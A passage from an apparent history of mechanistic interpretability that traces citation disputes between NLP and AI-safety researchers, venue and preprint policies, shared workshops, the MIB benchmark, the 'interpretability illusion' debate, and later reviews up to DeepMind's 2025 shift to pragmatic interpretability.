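The central idea was decades old, but Bricken's and Cunningham's groups, whose papers made the technique popular, did not hide what they borrowed. Both cited Olshausen and Field's research and the paper by Yun and colleagues. They applied the idea at a larger scale and for a new purpose. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the brain, and the researchers behind SPINE wanted word vectors that people could read. Bricken and Cunningham wanted units for reverse engineering a model, so they also had to ask whether the model used the units they found.

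Saphra and Wiegreffe count sparse autoencoders as a kind of probe that needs no labels, and argue that they inherit many of the objections to probes from earlier NLP research, including the need for interventions to check the results. Sparse autoencoders also assume that a model builds its activations by adding features together and uses only a few at a time. Someone who knew only the work from 2023 onwards would find the sparse coding papers in its reference lists, but could easily miss the older arguments about what a readable feature proves.

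| Later work | Same operation? | Earlier work cited? | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Yes, it copies an activation between runs and measures the indirect effect | Vig and colleagues, yes; Geiger and colleagues, no | Noise as the corruption, and a method for editing facts |
| Causal scrubbing (Redwood Research) | Partly, it also tests an algorithm by swapping activations | Geiger and colleagues, no | Randomises everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant |
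| Attribution patching (Nanda) | Nearly, it applies a saliency-style calculation to activations | Activation patching, yes | Fast estimates for every activation in a model |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Yes for adding the vector, no for finding it | Subramani and colleagues, yes | Needs no optimisation |
| Sparse autoencoders (Bricken and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues) | Largely, they minimise the same kind of loss as sparse coding | Olshausen and Field, yes; Yun and colleagues, yes | Larger scale, and use in reverse engineering |

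## 2023 and 2024: the quarrel over citations and venues

In 2023 safety-community researchers began publishing at academic conferences, where people who had studied language models for years were likely to read their papers. Some of those readers complained on Twitter that the newcomers did not know the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint six such complaints, five from 2023 and one from 2024, with the writers' permission.

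### Six complaints

Belinkov made the most specific complaint. He called the representation engineering paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues "important work" but objected that it failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines (existing methods against which researchers compare a new one). Leaving out a baseline affects more than credit, because a method that beats a weak baseline may be no better than existing methods. Zou and colleagues did not, however, present the paper as mechanistic interpretability.

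Shauli Ravfogel, another NLP researcher, tweeted that many of the claims in a post that used an autoencoder had appeared before, that the post did not acknowledge much of the previous work, and that this was "not atypical". The tweet does not name the post. If Ravfogel meant Anthropic's 2023 article on sparse autoencoders, the complaint about credit is only partly fair, since Bricken and colleagues cited earlier work on sparse coding, though they may have left out NLP papers that reported similar facts about language models. Ravfogel also suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder. Settling that question would require a comparison with simpler methods.

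Yoav Artzi's complaint was milder. Something in the new work reminded Artzi of distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through context, and of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. Artzi granted that current models "probably do it much better" but thought the ability was "likely not new". Saphra and Wiegreffe quote "not new" as a verdict on work from the mechanistic interpretability community. In the full tweet, the words describe an ability of language models, so Artzi was questioning whether a finding was new, not accusing anyone of reusing a method.

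Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The tweet names no paper and gives no details, so nobody can check it, but it suggests that Andreas had seen this happen more than once. In 2024, Tim Davidson tweeted that he had watched the mechanistic interpretability community "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies", which are shapes such as a ring, whose hole distinguishes it from a line or a flat sheet. Davidson found this exciting as well as concerning. His complaint was more about wasted effort than about credit, since he recommended another researcher's work so that people could "skip some steps".

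Michael Saxon blamed both ACL and a "significant contingent" of people who studied large language models without meaningfully engaging with ACL papers. He argued that ACL's policies put early-career NLP researchers at a disadvantage, because they could not post and publicise their work as freely as people who published mainly at ICLR, CVPR or NeurIPS. If he was right, some of the earlier work was hard to notice partly because of NLP researchers' own rules.

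These tweets show that established NLP researchers were annoyed, and roughly why. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to illustrate a divide they had already seen, so the tweets can't be used to judge how many others agreed. Only Belinkov identifies the criticised work clearly enough for a reader to look it up, and several of the other tweets are jokes or asides.

Saphra and Wiegreffe include no replies from the people criticised, but two responses from the safety community are available from other exchanges. A member of Redwood Research's team admitted on LessWrong to forgetting to cite Geiger's papers, and Nanda later conceded a point about where the community published.

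### The invitation to ACL venues

Also in 2023, Belinkov invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to NLP venues for review, in a tweet that began "We are interested!" He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. Even if the researchers disagreed with other approaches, he wrote, "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow".

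His request connects the dispute over venues with the dispute over citations. Reviewers in an ACL interpretability track are among the people most likely to know the literature on probes and attention, and they can ask for a missing reference before a paper appears. A post on LessWrong gets comments from a different set of readers. A general machine learning conference falls in between, since NLP researchers publish and review there too. For example, Vig and colleagues published their study of gender bias at NeurIPS, and Meng and colleagues published the ROME paper there.

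The organisers of BlackboxNLP had started reaching out at least a year earlier. The invited speakers at BlackboxNLP (2022) included Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, introduced in the programme as the lead author of a "recent mechanistic interpretability paper" (the one on induction heads), and David Bau, who spoke about ROME and causal mediation analysis. Saphra, Wiegreffe and Belinkov were all on the organising committee, so they knew about Anthropic's work by 2022, even if many of their colleagues did not.

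The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Singapore on 7 December, alongside EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. It ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability (BlackboxNLP, 2023). The organisers had invited researchers from the other community, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the panel discussed the divide between the two.

Nanda made his concession at this panel. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun to submit to general machine learning conferences, as Nanda had with his grokking study. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this effort had not extended to the specialised NLP tracks and workshops, which had similar aims and methods, and that Nanda conceded this. He was not conceding that anyone had reinvented earlier work. Nanda himself was an exception, since he had a paper with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg at the workshop that day. They had used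 probes, the most familiar tool in NLP interpretability, to read the state of an Othello board from the activations of a model trained on the game's moves.

The habit seems to have persisted. In slides for a late 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach", though they give no attendance figures. They also say that these researchers preferred machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own. Exceptions included the paper on attribution patching that Syed, Rager and Conmy published at BlackboxNLP that year.

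That preference can be explained without assuming hostility to NLP. Many of the researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Their questions were about neural networks in general, including networks that classify images or play Othello, and researchers who want to reach people building all kinds of AI systems have a reason to choose NeurIPS or ICLR over a language conference. To NLP researchers, the same choice looked like avoidance. They had built an interpretability track and a large workshop, and then watched a fast-growing group publish its work on language models elsewhere.

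### The rule on preprints

One obstacle was ACL's anonymity period. Reviewers for ACL conferences are not told who wrote a submission, but a preprint under the authors' names could reveal it. Until 2024, ACL therefore did not treat a submission as anonymous if its authors posted or updated such a preprint between one month before the deadline and the decision.

If the deadline was 15 June, authors who posted their paper on 10 May could still submit it, but those who finished on 20 May had to choose between posting it straight away and submitting it. If they submitted, they had to wait months to put a version online under their own names. This gave researchers used to publishing on LessWrong the day a result was ready a strong reason to go elsewhere. It also held back NLP researchers who wanted others to notice their work quickly, which was Saxon's complaint.

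ACL surveyed its members before changing the rule. Its *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* proposed letting authors post their papers at any time and mention them whenever they liked, including on social media. ACL adopted its working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024, and the ACL deadline of 15 February was the first with no anonymity period. Submissions still had to be anonymous, and authors were to avoid publicising them too heavily.

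Saphra and Wiegreffe call the old rule "a discouraging factor", which seems fair for the main conferences. The rule does not explain why so few people from the safety community came to BlackboxNLP, which in both 2022 and 2023 accepted papers already on preprint servers, regardless of when they were posted. Some researchers may have assumed that the stricter ACL rule applied there too. But if the rule had been the main obstacle, attendance should have risen after the repeal, and Saphra and Wiegreffe still described it as rare ten months later. Ten months is a short time for habits to change, so the rule may have mattered somewhat more than the continued low attendance suggests.

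The repeal also had a downside. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher tracked preprints for about 47,000 publications and analysed 1,900 peer reviews. By 2025, elite institutions were posting preprints more often than others (52% against 36%), and reviewers who knew who the authors were gave inflated scores to papers from elite institutions. The anonymity period was supposed to limit this kind of bias. Saxon argued that the rule hurt early-career researchers, but those at less prestigious universities may also have lost some protection when it was repealed.

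### Why NLP researchers took up the name

While some NLP researchers complained about the safety community, others began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mostly to incentives. "Students need advisors," they write. "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor who uses the label may attract students interested in the subject and may qualify for money from its funders. The label also signals that a researcher is part of a widely followed conversation.

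Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some evidence for each part of this. On students, they quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who asked people not yet in a PhD programme which area most excited them and found that "overwhelmingly the answer was 'mechanistic interpretability'". Rush did not say how many people were asked, and was unsure how the enthusiasm had come about. On money, they cite the grant records of charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and supports a lot of AI safety research. They write that these charities have given millions for mechanistic interpretability. The pizza refers to student societies that discuss existential risk over meals.

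All of this shows that researchers could benefit from the label, but not that anyone adopted it for that reason. Evidence of that motive might be that researchers changed how they described their work shortly before applying for a grant, or that those who received safety money used the term more than similar colleagues who did not. Saphra and Wiegreffe report nothing of this kind. As evidence that NLP researchers took up the term to signal their engagement, they cite a 2024 tweet in which Nanda said he was happy that many people who did not seem to identify with effective altruism now used it. Nanda did not mention NLP researchers in particular, or anyone's motives.

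Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that the mechanistic interpretability community accounts for much of the current growth in interpretability research, citing the survey by Räuker, Casper and colleagues. That survey is weak support, because it dates from 2022 and Casper had used it to show how few of its topics the safety community worked on. Interpretability research also grew in places where that community rarely appeared. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the fastest growth of any track that had existed throughout. The category includes studies of how models behave, so it is unclear how many of those papers looked inside a model, but the figures show that NLP interpretability was growing at its own venues before the anonymity rule changed.

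A plainer explanation for the label is that it described what people were doing. In a talk at an ACL workshop, Wiegreffe (2023) divided the study of language models into "prompting + querying", which means giving a model text and observing its answers, and "mechanistic interpretability", which means trying to match the model's parameters or representations to functions that people can understand. The second definition is close to the broad technical sense of the term, and by 2023 NLP researchers had a new use for it. Models had become good enough at following instructions that researchers could study them by asking questions, so those who still studied their internals needed a more specific term than "interpretability", which covers both approaches.

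Antoine Bosselut's invited talk at the 2023 workshop, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", fits this explanation. Part of it was about finding small subnetworks responsible for particular pieces of a model's knowledge. That resembles the search for circuits, so the word "mechanistic" suits the work, whatever Bosselut's reasons for choosing it.

NLP researchers may also have picked up the vocabulary along with the ideas. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the discovery of induction heads excited the NLP interpretability community and research on circuits inspired some of its members. Someone who starts looking for circuits after reading Anthropic's articles would naturally describe the work in Anthropic's terms. That choice of terms would look the same as a bid for attention, but the researcher's methods would have changed too.

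Another possibility is that few people changed their label. If most students entering the field from 2023 onwards learned the new name first, its share of use would rise even if every established researcher kept their existing label. Rush's informal poll fits this explanation at least as well as the one about incentives, since it concerned people who had not yet begun a PhD.

By one crude measure, adoption of the term was still limited at the end of 2023. BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) lists mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics, but none of the 29 full papers has "mechanistic" in its title. One of the shorter abstracts in the programme has "mechanistically" in its title. A paper can also use the term only in its text, which this measure would miss.

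Incentives probably had some influence, since academics need students and money and the label was associated with both. But the evidence does not separate this from the other explanations, and more than one could be true. It would be easier to tell them apart if funders lost interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the alignment community might turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its generous resources with it. People who had used the name mainly for the money would then have little reason to keep it, while those who found it a good description could go on using it.

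The two groups still had different interests after they came to share a name. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract computers, while the other community worked more on circuits, how abilities emerge during training, and topics from Anthropic's recent publications. Saphra and Wiegreffe worry that the shared name hides a division that leads people to duplicate research. This is plausible, though a searchable common term could also help people find each other's papers.

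### What the citation studies measured

The complaints on Twitter imply that safety-community researchers cite NLP interpretability less than they should, which somebody could check by counting citations. Two citation studies come close to testing this.

Mosbach and colleagues studied whether interpretability research had influenced the rest of NLP. They collected every paper published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, along with the papers that cited them, for a graph of 185,384 papers. They used conference records to identify which of the original papers belonged to the interpretability track. For the others, they trained a classifier to guess the track from the title and abstract. On two sets of papers with known labels, it identified interpretability papers correctly about 78% and 88% of the time.

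The study compared tracks by how often a randomly drawn paper from one had more citations than a randomly drawn paper from the other, so equal tracks would score 50%. Unlike an average, this measure is not easily distorted by a handful of famous papers. Among papers from 2023, interpretability papers had more citations than machine translation papers 57.1% of the time, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, as was also true of other tracks.

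Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Among these outsiders, 60% said that interpretability research had given them ideas for their own research. Of all 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability important. People who worked on it thought it had contributed less to progress in NLP than outsiders did. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so it may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

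NLP as a whole was therefore not ignoring its interpretability researchers, which helps explain why perceived neglect by newcomers in the same area annoyed them. But the study cannot show whether the newcomers did neglect them. The classifier sorts papers by subject, so it would put a circuits study from Anthropic and one from an NLP group in the same category. A citation from the first to the second would count as a citation within interpretability.

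The other study covers more fields. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, assembled 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in NLP, machine learning and computer vision. For each pair of fields they calculated

propensity = observed links / links expected if papers chose their targets regardless of field

If a third of all the papers were about NLP and two thirds of the links from NLP papers went to other NLP papers, the propensity would be 2.

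For 2022 to 2024, they report that papers in each field linked to one another 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected. Those links come from a graph based largely on similarities between papers, so they are not necessarily citations. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations between papers in the collection, the range fell to between 2.0 and 2.3. NLP and vision were the most isolated pair. Machine learning papers cited NLP papers at only 0.38 times the expected rate, while vision papers cited machine learning papers at 1.12 times the expected rate.

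The low rate at which machine learning papers cite NLP suggests another explanation for the omissions that drew complaints. Researchers who learned to write papers for NeurIPS may have picked up the habits of a field that seldom cites ACL papers, in which case the omissions were not peculiar to the safety community. Saphra's count of citations at ICML suggests the same. Muntakim and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found fields becoming more insular and citing more recent work. However, the low rate is partly due to a difference in subject, since most machine learning papers are not about language and have no reason to cite research on grammar in BERT.

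This study cannot separate the two interpretability communities either, and its choice of venues is badly suited to the dispute. Its only machine learning venue is NeurIPS, so it leaves out ICLR, where the paper on the John and Mary sentences and Nanda's grokking paper appeared. It also omits the NLP workshop BlackboxNLP, Anthropic's web articles and LessWrong posts. Sorting by venue would also put the ROME paper in machine learning, even though Belinkov co-wrote it.

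Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison. A researcher could take all the papers that use a single technique, such as activation patching, sort them by their lead authors' backgrounds, as Saphra and Wiegreffe propose, and count how many in each group cite the earliest relevant NLP papers. If, say, 80% of the NLP group cited Vig and colleagues and only 30% of the safety group did, the complaint would have solid support. If both groups were near 40%, the problem would be general forgetfulness. Sorting the papers would be the hard part, because many of those published since 2023 have authors from both communities.

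## 2024 to 2026: shared workshops, benchmarks and reviews

In August 2024 David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT held the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI, in Boston. Bau had co-written the ROME paper, and Tegmark is a physicist who works on AI safety. The workshop used the newer community's name, but its call for submissions covered "all aspects of interpretability" and allowed work that had already appeared elsewhere (NEMI, *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, 2024). The schedule lists a closing keynote by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, followed by a panel on the state of the field (NEMI, 2024). Bau chaired the panel, which included Belinkov and Byron Wallace, who co-wrote a 2019 paper arguing that attention is not explanation.

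### Workshops under the newer name

More NLP researchers helped run the later New England meetings. The senior committee listed in NEMI (2025) included Jacob Andreas, who had joked two years earlier about people reinventing probing, and Najoung Kim, an organiser of BlackboxNLP. It also included Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, known for work on explainable AI. The list of topics included probes and feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. Nanda's 2022 guide had listed probes and saliency maps as non-mechanistic.

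Saphra and Mueller were on the senior committee of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (NEMI, 2026). It received over 100 submissions and drew nearly 300 people, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). The communities involved can mix more easily at a regional meeting like this one, though, because Boston's universities employ people from all of them, and those people can attend without choosing between conferences.

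The first large international workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024, three weeks before the first New England workshop. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, called it the first academic workshop on the subject and a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy. BlackboxNLP had been running since 2018, however, so the ICML workshop was the first only in using the name. The post also welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. A year earlier, Casper had heard colleagues use "traditional" for research outside their community.

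The ICML organisers gave the separation between groups as a reason for meeting. They wrote that much of the work still took place in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia using slightly different notation and terms. The committee included Nanda, Tegmark, Geiger and Lawrence Chan, who had worked on causal scrubbing. In 2022, Chan's team had forgotten to cite Geiger's papers, but the organisers' call for papers listed causal scrubbing together with the earlier work by Geiger and by Vig.

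The organisers accepted 93 papers. Saphra and Geiger joined a panel with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. But in their call for papers, the organisers still treated probing as outside the field, asking where mechanistic interpretability was useful "in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing". They also refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, so an NLP researcher with a paper in that summer's ACL proceedings could not present it at the workshop.

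The next workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno. In the July call, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the organisers welcomed any submission that argued convincingly that it furthered the field. In August they added that they took "an expansive view" of what this could mean. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, including Nanda, Geiger, Wiegreffe and Julius Adebayo, lead author of the 2018 sanity checks paper on saliency maps.

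Been Kim, a co-author of that paper, gave a talk at the workshop titled *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (2025). The rest of the title describes it as fifteen years of research in fifteen minutes, which would start the history around 2010, a decade before Olah introduced the term. Olah also gave a talk by video, *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025). He had coined the term to distinguish his work from research on saliency maps, and the workshop now included people who had studied those maps for years.

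On the same day at NeurIPS, a different group launched a workshop on "cognitive interpretability", which applies the methods of cognitive science to neural networks. In the NeurIPS programme, they placed their subject between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability. They said AI researchers had been slow to adopt those methods partly because of "the separation between the fields and communities". One of the organisers, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, had given a keynote at the New England meeting that August, which suggests that researchers can belong to a shared community and still want a separate name for part of their work.

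For the third international workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, the organisers planned a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches to the field. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) also relaxed the rule on earlier publication to welcome papers accepted by the main ICML conference, and invited work at any stage. Its examples of suitable papers came from ICML and NeurIPS, and it did not mention ACL.

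### An argument about illusions

Researchers from the two communities had meanwhile argued about a method in papers instead of on Twitter. The method, distributed alignment search, extends the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues. In the original version, a researcher had to guess where a network stores a variable. Here the researcher still chooses a layer, but a training procedure finds the directions within the activation that matter. *RAVEL* (2024), a comparison of such methods, describes the procedure as learning a rotation of the activation and swapping only the first few coordinates of the result. If it learns a single direction u, the swap is

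h′ = h + [u · (h_source − h)] u

Here h is the activation in the current run and h_source is the activation in a run on a different input. Training adjusts u until the model's answers after the swap match the ones the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a swap can produce the right answers for the wrong reason. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were MATS participants. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 4 when some concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later part of the model uses this number. The second affects the output but is 0 on all ordinary inputs.

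A run without the concept gives (0, 0), and a run with it gives (4, 0). Replacing the whole activation has no effect on the output, because the second number stays at 0. But suppose training settles on the diagonal direction, u = (1, 1)/√2. Then

h′ = (0, 0) + (4/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

The second number is now 2, so the output changes as it would if the concept were in the input. No other direction would raise the second number further, so a procedure that searches for changes in the output may well choose this one. A researcher might then report that the model uses the concept along the diagonal, even though nothing at this location normally affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and say that the swap has activated a "dormant parallel pathway". They do not reject the method, but ask what further evidence would show that a direction is genuine.

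Wu, Geiger and five colleagues, mostly at Stanford, responded two months later with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They objected first that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good. For example, suppose one neuron stores a number x, a second stores −x, and the next layer adds the two. Copying the first neuron's value from a run where x is 4 into a run where x is 0 changes the sum from 0 to 4. It seems correct to say that the first neuron stores x and the next layer reads it.

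By the definition, however, this is an illusion, because the difference between the two neurons varies with x but has no effect, while their sum has an effect but is always 0 in normal operation. It is the earlier example with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron alone is a misleading explanation of what the network does on ordinary inputs, because the second neuron always cancels it, but the explanation is accurate as a description of what each part contributes.

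Wu and colleagues' second objection, an empirical one, was that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice came from how the team trained and evaluated the method. Other researchers can test this by changing the training set-up and checking whether the illusions persist. Wu and colleagues end their reply by crediting Makelov's team with having "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward".

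This exchange was more productive than the one on Twitter because each side named the paper it disagreed with and discussed a specific method. Nanda and Geiger still worked together six months later, when they helped to organise the ICML workshop. The dispute was about whether a method works, not who deserved credit for it. It therefore shows that some safety-community researchers were reading recent academic work on causality closely, but it is little evidence of whether they knew the older work on probes.

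A 2021 study of BERT by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, including Martin Wattenberg, had already used the word "illusion". The ICML organisers cited the study in their call and asked whether popular techniques were subject to illusions that nobody had noticed.

### A common test for methods

NLP researchers contributed a common standard for comparing methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025). Aaron Mueller, an organiser of BlackboxNLP, led the work. Until then, a team with a new way to find circuits could choose its own tasks and measure of success. *MIB* has two tracks and covers five models and four tasks, one of which uses sentences like the one about John and Mary.

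The first track is about finding circuits. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for each component's importance. The organisers measure how faithful each circuit is, meaning how much of the full model's performance it preserves when they disable everything else. They plot this against the circuit's size and take the area under the curve. Suppose method A preserves 60% of the performance with a tenth of the model and 90% with half of it, while method B preserves 20% and 95%. If both curves start at zero and end at 100%, joining the points with straight lines gives

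A: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

B: 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.575 + 0.5 × 0.975 ≈ 0.73

Method A wins because it finds the most important parts sooner, even though B has the better large circuit.

In the second track, entrants try to find where a model represents a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They submit a location in the model and a way to convert the activation there into more meaningful units. The organisers then change the unit that should stand for the variable and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. Geiger and colleagues applied the same test to BERT in 2020. The track applies it to sparse autoencoders, which safety-linked groups had made popular, as well as to distributed alignment search.

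In the initial results, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to remove were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables, while the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did no better than ordinary neurons. That comparison is somewhat unequal because, as *MIB* explains, distributed alignment search is supervised and its training uses the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without being told which variable to find. The result still matters to a researcher who already knows which variable to look for, since training a sparse autoencoder brought no advantage over using neurons for that purpose.

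BlackboxNLP built a competition on the benchmark. The organisers, who included Mueller and Belinkov, announced it in BlackboxNLP (2025), the call for that November's workshop in Suzhou. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants on the circuit-finding track improved results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose influence on the model was unstable. On the other track, the entries that improved most used non-linear functions or small neural networks to convert the activations.

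The second result calls for the caution that NLP researchers had learned from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, since a more flexible conversion may learn more of the task itself. Swapping activations is a stronger test than reading them because it shows whether the model's output changes, but a flexible conversion might still push the model towards the expected answer without using the model's own variable. Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar concern about swapping activations along a single direction.

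In 2026 BlackboxNLP added a special track for reproducing established results. BlackboxNLP (2026) explains that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some "interpretability illusions" in BERT and GPT-2 may be limited to particular datasets or models. The organisers asked for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new data, and acknowledged that such work is usually hard to publish. The ICML organisers had invited rigorous negative results in 2024, so by then both workshop series were making room for researchers who check others' findings.

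The label had become ordinary at ACL. In 2023 no full paper at BlackboxNLP had "mechanistic" in its title. By July 2026 the ACL conference's Findings volume included *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with "Actionable Mechanistic Interpretability" in its subtitle. Its many contributors include Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich, who has worked in NLP for decades.

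### Two reviews with many authors

Two long reviews brought together people who had rarely published with each other. The first, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025 and had 29 authors. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Many of the authors, including Nanda, worked at Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or smaller safety organisations. The academics included Bau, Geiger, Wattenberg and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. Casper, who had accused the safety community of reinvention two years earlier, also took part. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

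Sharkey and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the point that people use the term inconsistently, and then choose a technical meaning. For them, mechanistic interpretability is work that "investigates the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". They describe it as one of three threads in interpretability research:

- Researchers in the first thread build models that people can understand from the start, such as small decision trees.
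- Those in the second ask why a model made one particular decision, and often answer with saliency maps and similar methods.
- Those in the third ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. This is the mechanistic thread.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter who wrote a paper. The study of verb agreement by Finlayson and colleagues would qualify, since it examines how GPT-2 chooses verbs across many sentences. Probes also qualify. Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts and tries to work out what each part does. The other approach starts from a human concept and looks for the part that represents it, often with a probe. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had contrasted their mechanistic work with "top-down probing approaches". Four years later, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-authored the Sharkey review,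 which treats that kind of probing as one of the two approaches to mechanistic interpretability.

The review's history is less inclusive than its definition. In its account of the third thread, the early examples are studies of image networks from 2017 and 2020, and every study of language models dates from 2023 or later. A newcomer could read this account without learning that NLP researchers had asked similar questions for years. Sharkey and colleagues do cite some of that work later, when they discuss methods, including a 2019 study of neurons in language models and Jain and Wallace's paper on attention. On neurons with several meanings, they cite machine learning papers from 2015 and 2016, neuroscience, and a 1981 work by Geoffrey Hinton. Casper had asked for this sort of acknowledgement.

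In November 2026 Fazl Barez, who had helped to organise the first two international workshops, published the second review with 26 co-authors. Most of the group were at universities. The co-authors included Saphra, Geva, Yoshua Bengio, Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar. Casper had cited Bengio's 2012 article on representations as a precedent for superposition, and Sajjad and Elazar had both worked on the internals of language models in NLP before 2022. Only Geva and Biderman contributed to both reviews.

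Barez and colleagues tell a longer history, starting with a 1969 study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of what certain simple networks can and cannot represent. They then cover work from the 1980s on how networks spread a concept across many units, and treat probing, BERT and the dispute over attention separately before reaching the Circuits series. They also compare recent searches for circuits in language models with research from the 1990s that extracted simple abstract machines, called finite state automata, from recurrent networks. The review has a section on control tasks and selectivity, so newcomers who learn about probes from it also learn how probes can mislead.

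They describe the older work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability even where it predates the name, and write that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term". This gives earlier researchers credit that the popular guides had not given them, but it also applies the label to decades of research by people who never used it. An NLP researcher might welcome the recognition and still object to the label, because it came from the newer community even though the older one did much of the work.

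The second review, by Barez and colleagues, takes the unusual step of colour-coding citations in its overview of methods, with formally published work in orange and research without peer review in green. Readers can therefore see which methods rest on web articles and preprints, where much of the safety community's early work appeared. The colours show where a result was published, not how good it is, so an Anthropic article stays green even if many people have confirmed its findings.

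### Sharing a stage and sharing references

The workshops and reviews are good evidence that the communities now share events and, to a lesser extent, authorship. The same people appear on organising committees, panels and author lists, and several of them had criticised the divide or the newcomers. However, a few dozen people who enjoy working across the divide could account for most of the visible contact, while hundreds of others work as they did before. Geiger, for example, helped to run two of the three international workshops, co-wrote the reply to Makelov and contributed to the 2025 review. Bau and Mueller appear nearly as often.

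The evidence on citations is weaker. Calls for papers and large reviews do credit Vig, Geiger and some of the older NLP work, and the 2026 review does so more thoroughly than the 2025 one. But reviews are meant to cover the literature, and a group of nearly thirty authors is likely to include someone who remembers the older papers. The original complaints were about ordinary research papers, where researchers have less space and less reason to discuss earlier work, and nobody has yet counted the citations in those.

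Most of the visible movement of researchers has also been from NLP into mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers have joined the committees of workshops named after mechanistic interpretability, and Wiegreffe helped to run the largest of them. Nearly all the organisers listed in the BlackboxNLP calls for 2025 and 2026 worked at universities, and none listed an affiliation with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a safety organisation. The shared task may still have attracted entrants from the safety community. But the people most likely to notice that a paper has failed to cite the probing literature still gather at BlackboxNLP.

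## 2025 and 2026: the label widens and the dividing line moves

On 1 December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the new approach pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and use whichever method solved them. They asked whether this was "really mech interp", answered that it was not, and added that they didn't particularly care what the team was called.

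Nanda had taught the term to many of the people who now used it. His 2022 guide defined the field as reverse engineering and listed probes as a technique outside it. In 2025, he and his colleagues advised interpretability researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

### Why the DeepMind team changed direction

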